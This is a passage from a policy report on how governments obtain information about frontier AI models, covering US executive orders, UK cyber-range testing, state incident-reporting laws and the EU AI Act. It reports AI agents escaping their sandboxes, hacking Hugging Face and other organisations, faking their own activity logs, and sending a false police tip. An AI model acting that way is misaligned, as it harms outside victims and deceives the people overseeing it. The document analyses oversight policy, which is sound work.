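In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have told the bureau about any training run above the threshold that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

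The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Opponents had argued that the order burdened a young industry and stretched a law about defence production to cover commercial software in peacetime. The second objection is fairly strong, and Congress could have met it by passing a statute. Because the duty rested on an executive order, the next president could end it without Congress.

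### Access by agreement

The government's testing agreements continued after the order ended. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, its main work hardly changed. It still tests whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks, biological threats or chemical weapons.

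In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's policy. The government did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how early CAISI sees a model or what it may publish. That spring Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of CAISI director after four days, and Chris Fall took over. Sudden changes of leadership can hurt a body that depends on specialist staff and developers' trust.

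President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". It uses a classified benchmark of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.

Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners may get the model before the public does, so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power grids, before attackers have anything similar.

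| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports | None |
| Which models | Those above a public computing threshold | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| When the government hears | Before and during training | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| What it gets | Written answers | The model itself |

The 2026 order makes government access subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The rules on insider risk should limit which officials can handle a model, and the rules on use should limit what they can do with it. Together, these rules address much of the security objection to sharing models with a government. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a developer whose secrets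 leaked would have to rely on its own agreement or on other law.

The order also expressly bars officials from using its section on frontier models to impose "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on new AI models. Congress could still pass a licensing law. The bar does not mention compulsory reporting, although the order does not require any.

Classifying the benchmark makes sense because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to score well or badly on it. But under secrecy, developers cannot work out in advance whether their models are covered, which they could do under the 2023 order. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the government could widen or narrow its reviews without public notice and might use the early access period to impose "soft mandates" on developers.

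On 4 August White House officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others to review the voluntary framework that the order called for. The White House would not publish the framework, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. A small developer might want to take part but not know the terms. The reasons for classifying a hacking test do not obviously apply to the procedure for submitting a model.

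### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Several AI developers had recently disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and give staff enough authority to stop the model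 from hacking into systems.

The accord gives the government little information. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and neither account mentions a promise to pass them on to officials. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the agreed steps or had promised to. The accord leaves open the possibility that the steps will later become law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called for slower AI development, described the accord as only "a start".

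Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. An auditor with good access could find problems that a government test of a finished model would miss, such as staff ignoring their own rules. How much anyone outside the company learns will depend on the auditor's contract.

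Outside testers in Britain have been examining AI models since 2023, but Trump defended self-policing partly on the grounds that the models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to examine.

### How Britain tests a model

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government's science department. The government founded it in 2023 without legal power to demand access to a model or block its release, so the institute obtains access by agreement. At a summit at Bletchley Park that November, leading developers said they would let governments test their next models before release. In its first two years the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

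The institute builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and uses this access to test whether models can break into them without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company. The institute had deliberately left a way into that network.

It then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and did not plant a way in. Building the range took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. The times and costs below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest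 cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (released July 2026) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is enough to show that its success rate is high. If the true rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

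The conditions limit what follows from these numbers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets them out:

- The institute had switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse or limit help with hacking.
- The range had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding.
- It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.
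- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, though they had no login details.
- The models had no internet access.

The result therefore does not show that a criminal could use the public version to break into a well-guarded bank. But the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might do more with more time or better tools. The institute also expected the range to stay difficult for much longer.

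### What a written report would have left out

OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", in a safety document published on 17 November, but readers could not verify the rating from the document alone. One criterion for the rating is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target. The institute saw the models do this on a network that OpenAI had not built, and concluded that the rating was right.

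A test by a body with nothing to sell is a useful check on a company's rating of its own product, even when that rating is alarming. AI developers have an obvious reason to play down dangers, but they may also exaggerate them to gain a reputation for building the most powerful models.

Giving different models the same test also lets evaluators compare them. Developers choose their own tests, so two companies' reports may measure different things under different conditions, as Tesla's and Waymo's crash figures do. The institute ran three models on the same range and could measure how quickly models were improving. It plans to test other developers' models there too.

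Testers can also notice behaviour that nobody would have thought to ask about on a form. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to attack software suppliers without authorisation. A report on a model's capabilities would not necessarily reveal what it does unprompted. Both Astra models also carried out original security research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its test ranges.

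Testing carries its own risks, and a government that asks companies for their most dangerous models with the safeguards removed needs to be very good at containing them. The institute has reported that an AI agent did things it had no permission to do during a routine cyber test. On 1 October it described changes to the security of its tests and the work still to be done.

### What the testers do not see

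A developer decides which models to submit and when. The institute had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's safety document four days later. The institute had enough time to show that the model could break into the network, but little time to study anything unexpected. OpenAI would also have had little time to change the model if the results had been worse. The company says it launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. The institute published its results on 1 December, so the public could use the model for about two weeks without knowing what the government had found.

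Short tests are much better at proving that a model can do something than at proving that it cannot. If a model behaves dangerously in one run out of a thousand, twelve runs would have about a 1% chance of revealing this, and testers would need around 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. A model that fails every run might still have succeeded with more help. The institute accepts that this could be true of GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions.

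The American order leaves a larger gap for models that are never released to the public. It lets developers consult the government about models under development, but it ties the 30 days of access to a planned release. The day before the White House accord, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. That was probably a responsible decision, but under the order a model that stays inside the company never reaches the government testing stage, even though staff could still use it for research or to write code. Order 14110 would have covered OpenAI's model if its training run was large enough, because reports under that order began before training ended.

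The American benchmark also covers only cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack, and most of its text concerns computer security. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could fall below the threshold, though CAISI might still test it under its own agreements. The order does not require incident reports, and the federal government issued separate guidance on incidents in October 2026.

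Finally, the public may never learn the results. Some details of a model's hacking ability should stay secret. But if the benchmark, the framework and the agreements are also secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed a hard test, passed an easy one or was never tested.

### Should governments rely on consent?

Governments can arrange voluntary access faster than they can require companies to report. The White House had a framework to show companies nine weeks after Trump signed executive order 14409, while the quarterly reporting rule under executive order 14110 was still a proposal after more than a year. Because AI models change quickly, a test that companies agree to this month may be more useful than a better one that becomes compulsory in three years.

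Testing with a company's consent can also produce better information. Before release, OpenAI let the institute test a version of its model without cyber safeguards. With the safeguards on, the testers might mostly have measured how often the model refused to help. A law could require such access, but its drafters would have to anticipate the need, and a reluctant company could comply slowly and without explaining its results. Testers who work closely with a company's engineers can ask them about an odd result and rerun the test the same day.

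Developers sometimes act on what the testers find. In 2025 CAISI and the British institute examined the security of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. According to NIST (2025), the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, both companies described specific improvements they had made as a result. OpenAI said it had fixed two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them, whereas EPA's compulsory chemical tests took years.

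EPA's voluntary programme for nanomaterials missed most of the market, which shows the risk of relying on consent alone. AI has an advantage here because only a handful of well-known companies build frontier models, and people would notice if one refused to take part. This public pressure probably explains why so many have agreed. It works poorly on individual models, because a company can take part without ever mentioning a model that outsiders do not know exists.

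An institute that needs a company's permission to test its models may also hesitate to criticize that company. There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a result, and the British one has published some unflattering findings about OpenAI. But a company that disliked a report could legally provide its next model later, or not at all. If relations with one large developer broke down, the government could lose the ability to test that company's models when it had the most reason to do so.

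Voluntary testing would be much safer to rely on if developers also had a legal duty to tell the government which large models they have, including those they use only internally, and what tests they have run. Executive Order 14110 required roughly this. Only a few large companies would have to report, it would take them little work, and testers would then know which models to ask for.

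## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and American incident-reporting laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision.) California already had a law requiring developers to report serious AI incidents, and New York and Illinois had passed similar laws that were not yet in force. But the California law probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach, and the other two laws use the same definition of a reportable incident.

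### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents using internet access they should not have |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's responders find that agents have taken control of an internal system |
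| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after making some fixes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. When it announced the breach, Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent but did not yet know whose. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, when the two companies compared evidence.

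Once OpenAI knew, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. It told reporters that it had also contacted law enforcement and other authorities. It was much slower to understand the earlier warnings. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise in early July how significant the agents' behaviour was.

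Part of the information asymmetry was therefore within OpenAI. Some staff had seen worrying behaviour in May, and others investigated more of it in June and July, but nobody with authority connected these observations. A reporting law cannot make a company disclose a conclusion that nobody there has drawn, but requiring reports on the smaller, earlier events might lead someone to draw it sooner.

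### Was it a critical safety incident?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way. The definition covers only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models above the computing threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. A model can qualify without being on sale, which matters here because most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

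The definition has four categories, set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law.

| Category | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury | No, because nobody was reported hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No, because the law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage |
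| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No, for lack of any injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, under certain conditions | Arguable |

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the think tank LawAI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) break the last category into three elements and find each uncertain.

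First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions to cheat on a test, which could count. But they may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later reported that outside investigators from the research group METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to describe as anything but deception.

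The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This wording is narrower than the accounts in KQED and Mission Local, which both describe the exception as if it covered safety evaluations in general. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well models could hack an assigned target, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company, so the exception probably does not apply.

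Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because the breach did limited financial damage and fell far short of the mass casualties the law is meant to address. But the law lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and says the abilities they showed are a "critical shift in the security landscape". Having written this, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the breach had no bearing on the risk of a catastrophic attack.

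California took the narrower view. At a state legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, so unless OpenAI had briefed the state privately, he assessed the deception element without the best evidence for it.

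Judging by the law's text alone, the breach could plausibly count as a reportable incident, and a cautious developer might have reported it. But a developer that didn't report it would have had a reasonable defence. This is a bad result for a law that, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), aims to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy.

Arnold and Llerena object that the definition is circular. The report is supposed to prompt an investigation, but officials often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, until someone has investigated. EPA had the same difficulty with test rules under the original TSCA.

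The definition is narrow partly because of changes to the bill in 2025. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m and kept risk assessments of internal models from the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

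Updating the definition of a critical safety incident will probably take a new law. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend changes every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to this one. OpenAI's leaders had opposed the 2024 bill, but Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that in August the company asked the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards".

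### How the three state laws differ

New York and Illinois settled their definitions before the breach. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) dates the Illinois signing to 6 July, five days before the agents got into Hugging Face. The table draws on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

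| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
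| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m for the first violation, $3m for later ones | $1m for the first violation, $3m for later ones |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

California and Illinois also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

If the breach had been reportable, OpenAI could easily have met any of these deadlines. It linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, so it would have had until 23 July under a 72-hour rule and until 4 August under California's. It had disclosed the incident publicly by 21 July.

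The laws would have required much less information than OpenAI published. SB 53 requires a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The RAISE Act requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. OpenAI could have met these requirements in a paragraph without mentioning that its agents had been misbehaving since May. California and Illinois allow developers to amend their reports if they learn more later but do not require it, whereas NHTSA's order requires car companies to update theirs.

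California's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500m in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to. A $1m fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. NHTSA's maximum fine for a series of reporting violations is more than a hundred times as high.

SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which gives the state a way to act when an event falls outside the definition. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleging that OpenAI released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including assessments of loss of control. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework. Enforcing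 companies' own promises is a sensible way to regulate a field that changes quickly, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

The yearly audit in Illinois could catch some of what developers leave out. Auditors will see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. But the law tells them to check compliance with its section on safety frameworks, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. They will be able to examine whether a developer has a proper process for identifying incidents, but the law does not tell them to look for incidents the developer failed to report.

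### Summaries of risk from internal deployment

SB 53 also requires regular reports that do not depend on an incident. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. Illinois has copied this requirement. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for these summaries and for incident reports, which the public can also file.

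This partly fills the gap left by voluntary testing before release, because officials can learn something about models that a company uses but does not sell, such as the prototype in the Hugging Face breach.

The developer largely decides how much they learn. It can propose a different schedule, as long as that is reasonable. It summarises its own assessments, and the law sets no minimum standard for them. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty can lead companies to assess less, or less rigorously, because they only have to summarise the assessments they carry out. The hypothetical firm at the start preferred not to study its product because of the same incentive. SB 53 limits the problem a little by requiring each large developer to publish how it assesses internal risks, including the risk of a model evading oversight, and to do what it has published.

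The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and only officials with a specific need may read them. There is a good case for this secrecy, since an account of what an unreleased model can do would interest both competitors and thieves. But it limits what the state can do with the information. SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass incident reports to the federal government but has no similar provision for the summaries. Arnold and Llerena argue that the summaries are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security, which state agencies are poorly equipped to handle.

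California will publish a yearly report, starting in 2027, with anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no known case of agents breaking out had clearly met the definition of such an incident by the end of November 2026. The first report could therefore show few or no incidents for a year in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' systems.

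### What the other companies disclosed

In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and that the other developers' silence did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Within months, similar incidents involving Google's and Meta's models became public.

Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the California hearing that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach had led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. It found three cases in which its model Claude had got into the systems of real organisations. An outside contractor had mistakenly left a test connected to the internet, although the instructions stated that Claude had no internet access. A transcript of her testimony is in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). This is some of the best evidence for sharing incident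 reports between companies, because Anthropic apparently already had the records but had no reason to search them before the disclosure.

The companies took very different amounts of time to disclose incidents, and the delays occurred at different stages. In the Philadelphia case, nearly all the delay came before Anthropic detected its model's false tip in late September. Anthropic told the police soon afterwards and published an account on 9 October.

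One of OpenAI's agents broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before telling the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The case was in the news by 23 September. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

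Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, in response to questions from *The Wall Street Journal*.

A shorter legal deadline would help in only some of these cases. It could have made OpenAI notify an authority about the Medicare breach sooner, if the breach had been reportable. It would not have helped with the Philadelphia tip, because the reporting period would not have begun until late September. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois law requires a developer to tell the victim or publish an account of the incident, so Google could have complied with both and still delayed telling the public.

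An organisation whose systems an agent has entered needs to know at once, even from an incomplete account, so that it can check for damage and change its passwords. First findings are often wrong and a false alarm can do harm, but these are much stronger reasons to delay publication than to delay notifying a victim.

### Federal guidance and subpoenas

No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains which general rules might apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. If a model does something alarming in a test and neither investors nor personal data are affected,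 the developer may not have to tell anyone. A bill in Congress would require reports of behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

In October 2026, three federal bodies, NIST, the NSA and CISA (the cybersecurity agency), published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The guidance uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI and defines two kinds of event much more broadly than the state laws do.

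A control incident occurs when agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that break the operator's rules or get around its security. It can happen in training, testing or ordinary use, even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The Hugging Face breach was clearly a control incident under this definition. What OpenAI's responders found on 5 July was also one, although no outsider had yet been harmed. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably qualify too, since the guidance gives unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example. Officials would not have to decide whether the model was deceptive or estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The definition excludes cases in which a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, because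 someone instructed the agent to act.

The guidance recommends ten practices. Companies should set criteria in advance for recognising incidents and near misses and for scoring their severity. After an incident, they should collect, keep and analyse the evidence, and verify that containment works before letting the agents resume. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, two days after finding a serious compromise, and the agents were on the internet again a day later. The last three practices are to coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information with the public.

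Companies face no penalty for ignoring this federal guidance, but California's SB 53 could give it some legal force. The state may designate a federal guidance document as an alternative to its own reporting rules if the document's standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to follow the document would then break California law if it failed to meet those standards. Illinois has a similar provision, but there the federal standard must also require independent audits, which voluntary guidance cannot do.

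The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has instead sought to compel companies to provide information. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

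A subpoena is a request for information in the sense used here, and it can obtain far more than the four items in a state incident report, such as internal emails that show who knew about a warning and when. But the FTC has to know what to ask for, and it usually asks after the harm is done. Its authority also covers only unfair or deceptive practices. According to Merken and Scarcella, it could act if a company concealed known dangers or made inaccurate claims about its safeguards. The FTC therefore has more to check when a company has made detailed public claims about safety than when it has said almost nothing.

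### Near misses and internal models

Arnold and Llerena would decide which incidents companies must report by how much the government could learn from them, rather than by how much harm they did. Companies would report behaviour that was unexpected, that showed advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or that exposed a failure of safety or security. They would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. An agency could revise the list of reportable events, because some kinds will stop being informative once people understand them.

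GovAI likewise wants mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal deployment. It also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases and a requirement that developers fix the failures they find.

If OpenAI had been obliged to report what its responders found on 5 July, a 72-hour deadline would have made the report due on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 20 July, a week after the breach ended.

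A state official would probably not have prevented the breach in those three days. A reporting requirement would more likely have helped by making someone at OpenAI write down what had happened, check whether it had happened before and get a senior person to approve the answer. The leaders who missed the warnings from May and June might then have learned of them.

GovAI also recommends better ways of tracing an agent's actions to the company running it, and rules on what data developers must keep. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not learn whose it was until four days later. If OpenAI had not found the connection, Hugging Face might still not know. Data retention matters too, since Anthropic could find its three old incidents only because it had kept the logs.

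One objection to wider reporting is the work it requires. A company can write a few lines about an incident quickly, but a full account takes much longer. OpenAI needed more than a month, and help from several outside organisations, to produce its technical report. The engineers who can explain an incident are also the ones trying to stop it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies first file a brief notice, then a fuller report once they have dealt with the problem or when officials ask for it. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports.

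Over-reporting is a more serious problem. Anthropic's search found about one break-in for every 47,000 test logs, so reporting every break-in would take little work. Near misses are likely to be far more common, since agents under test often try things they are not supposed to do. If one log in a thousand contained a minor attempt to get around a restriction, the same search would have produced 141 reports, and a company may run far more tests than the search covered. NHTSA declined to collect reports of near misses from car companies because of the burden.

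NASA's trained analysts handle more than 8,000 aviation reports a month, but California's emergency office has many other duties. A reasonable compromise would be to require prompt individual reports only when an agent gains access to a system it was meant to be kept out of, and quarterly totals for lesser attempts. Companies would need to count these attempts in the same way, because otherwise a developer that watched for them more closely would seem more dangerous.

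The remaining objection is that reports could leak. In early July OpenAI had just discovered a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which it reported to the supplier on 6 July. A detailed report to a state agency that week would have been valuable to any hacker who obtained it. Exempting reports from public-records laws does not protect them from theft, and sharing them with more agencies, as Arnold and Llerena propose, gives hackers more places to steal them from.

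A first notice could give only the date, the model and whether its agents had reached systems outside the company. Officials would then need a way to get the technical details if the notice worried them. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review the reports it receives, but gives it no express power to demand more information.

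## The European Union's power to demand information from AI companies

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had much stronger powers over AI developers than California's emergency office. It can demand documents and answers, test models, and fine developers that refuse or mislead it. The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office, under the AI Act. The Act's rules on general-purpose models cover models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

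The duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the power to enforce them, but companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that had adopted compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

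### What developers must record and report

The duties increase with the capability of the model.

| Duty | Who has it | When the AI Office gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | Developers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for some open-source ones | On request |
| Notice that a model is in the systemic-risk class (Article 52) | Developers of the most capable models | Within two weeks |
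| Risk assessment, testing and security (Article 55) | The same | On request |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 55) | The same | "Without undue delay" |
| Model reports (Code of Practice) | Developers of the most capable models that signed the code | Normally by the time of release |

The technical documentation describes a model's design, how the developer trained it, where the data came from and how much computing and energy the training took. Developers must also publish a summary of the training data.

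Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. GPT-4 probably exceeded the European threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them fail, and must assess and reduce the risks. A developer that has no test results must therefore produce some, which REACH also requires but California's law does not.

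The voluntary Code of Practice, completed in 2025, sets out one way to comply with these duties. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance by other means. A signatory's model report describes the model, the results of the risk assessment and the safety measures, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. This explanation helps a regulator because it commits the company to an argument that outsiders can later compare with events.

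The code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Type of serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

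The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so the five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July.

The Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This is much weaker than a safe harbour, because the company can still be fined for what the report reveals.

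The code also addresses the kind of internal confusion that slowed OpenAI's response to its early warnings. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must decide who oversees risk, who is responsible for managing it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that the process works. They must also give these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. A company can formally comply and still ignore an alert, but an investigator would know whom to ask about it.

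### From a question to a fine

The AI Office would normally begin with Article 91, which lets the Commission request the documentation a developer must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must give the legal basis, purpose and deadline of the request, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The office may talk informally with the developer before a request is sent.

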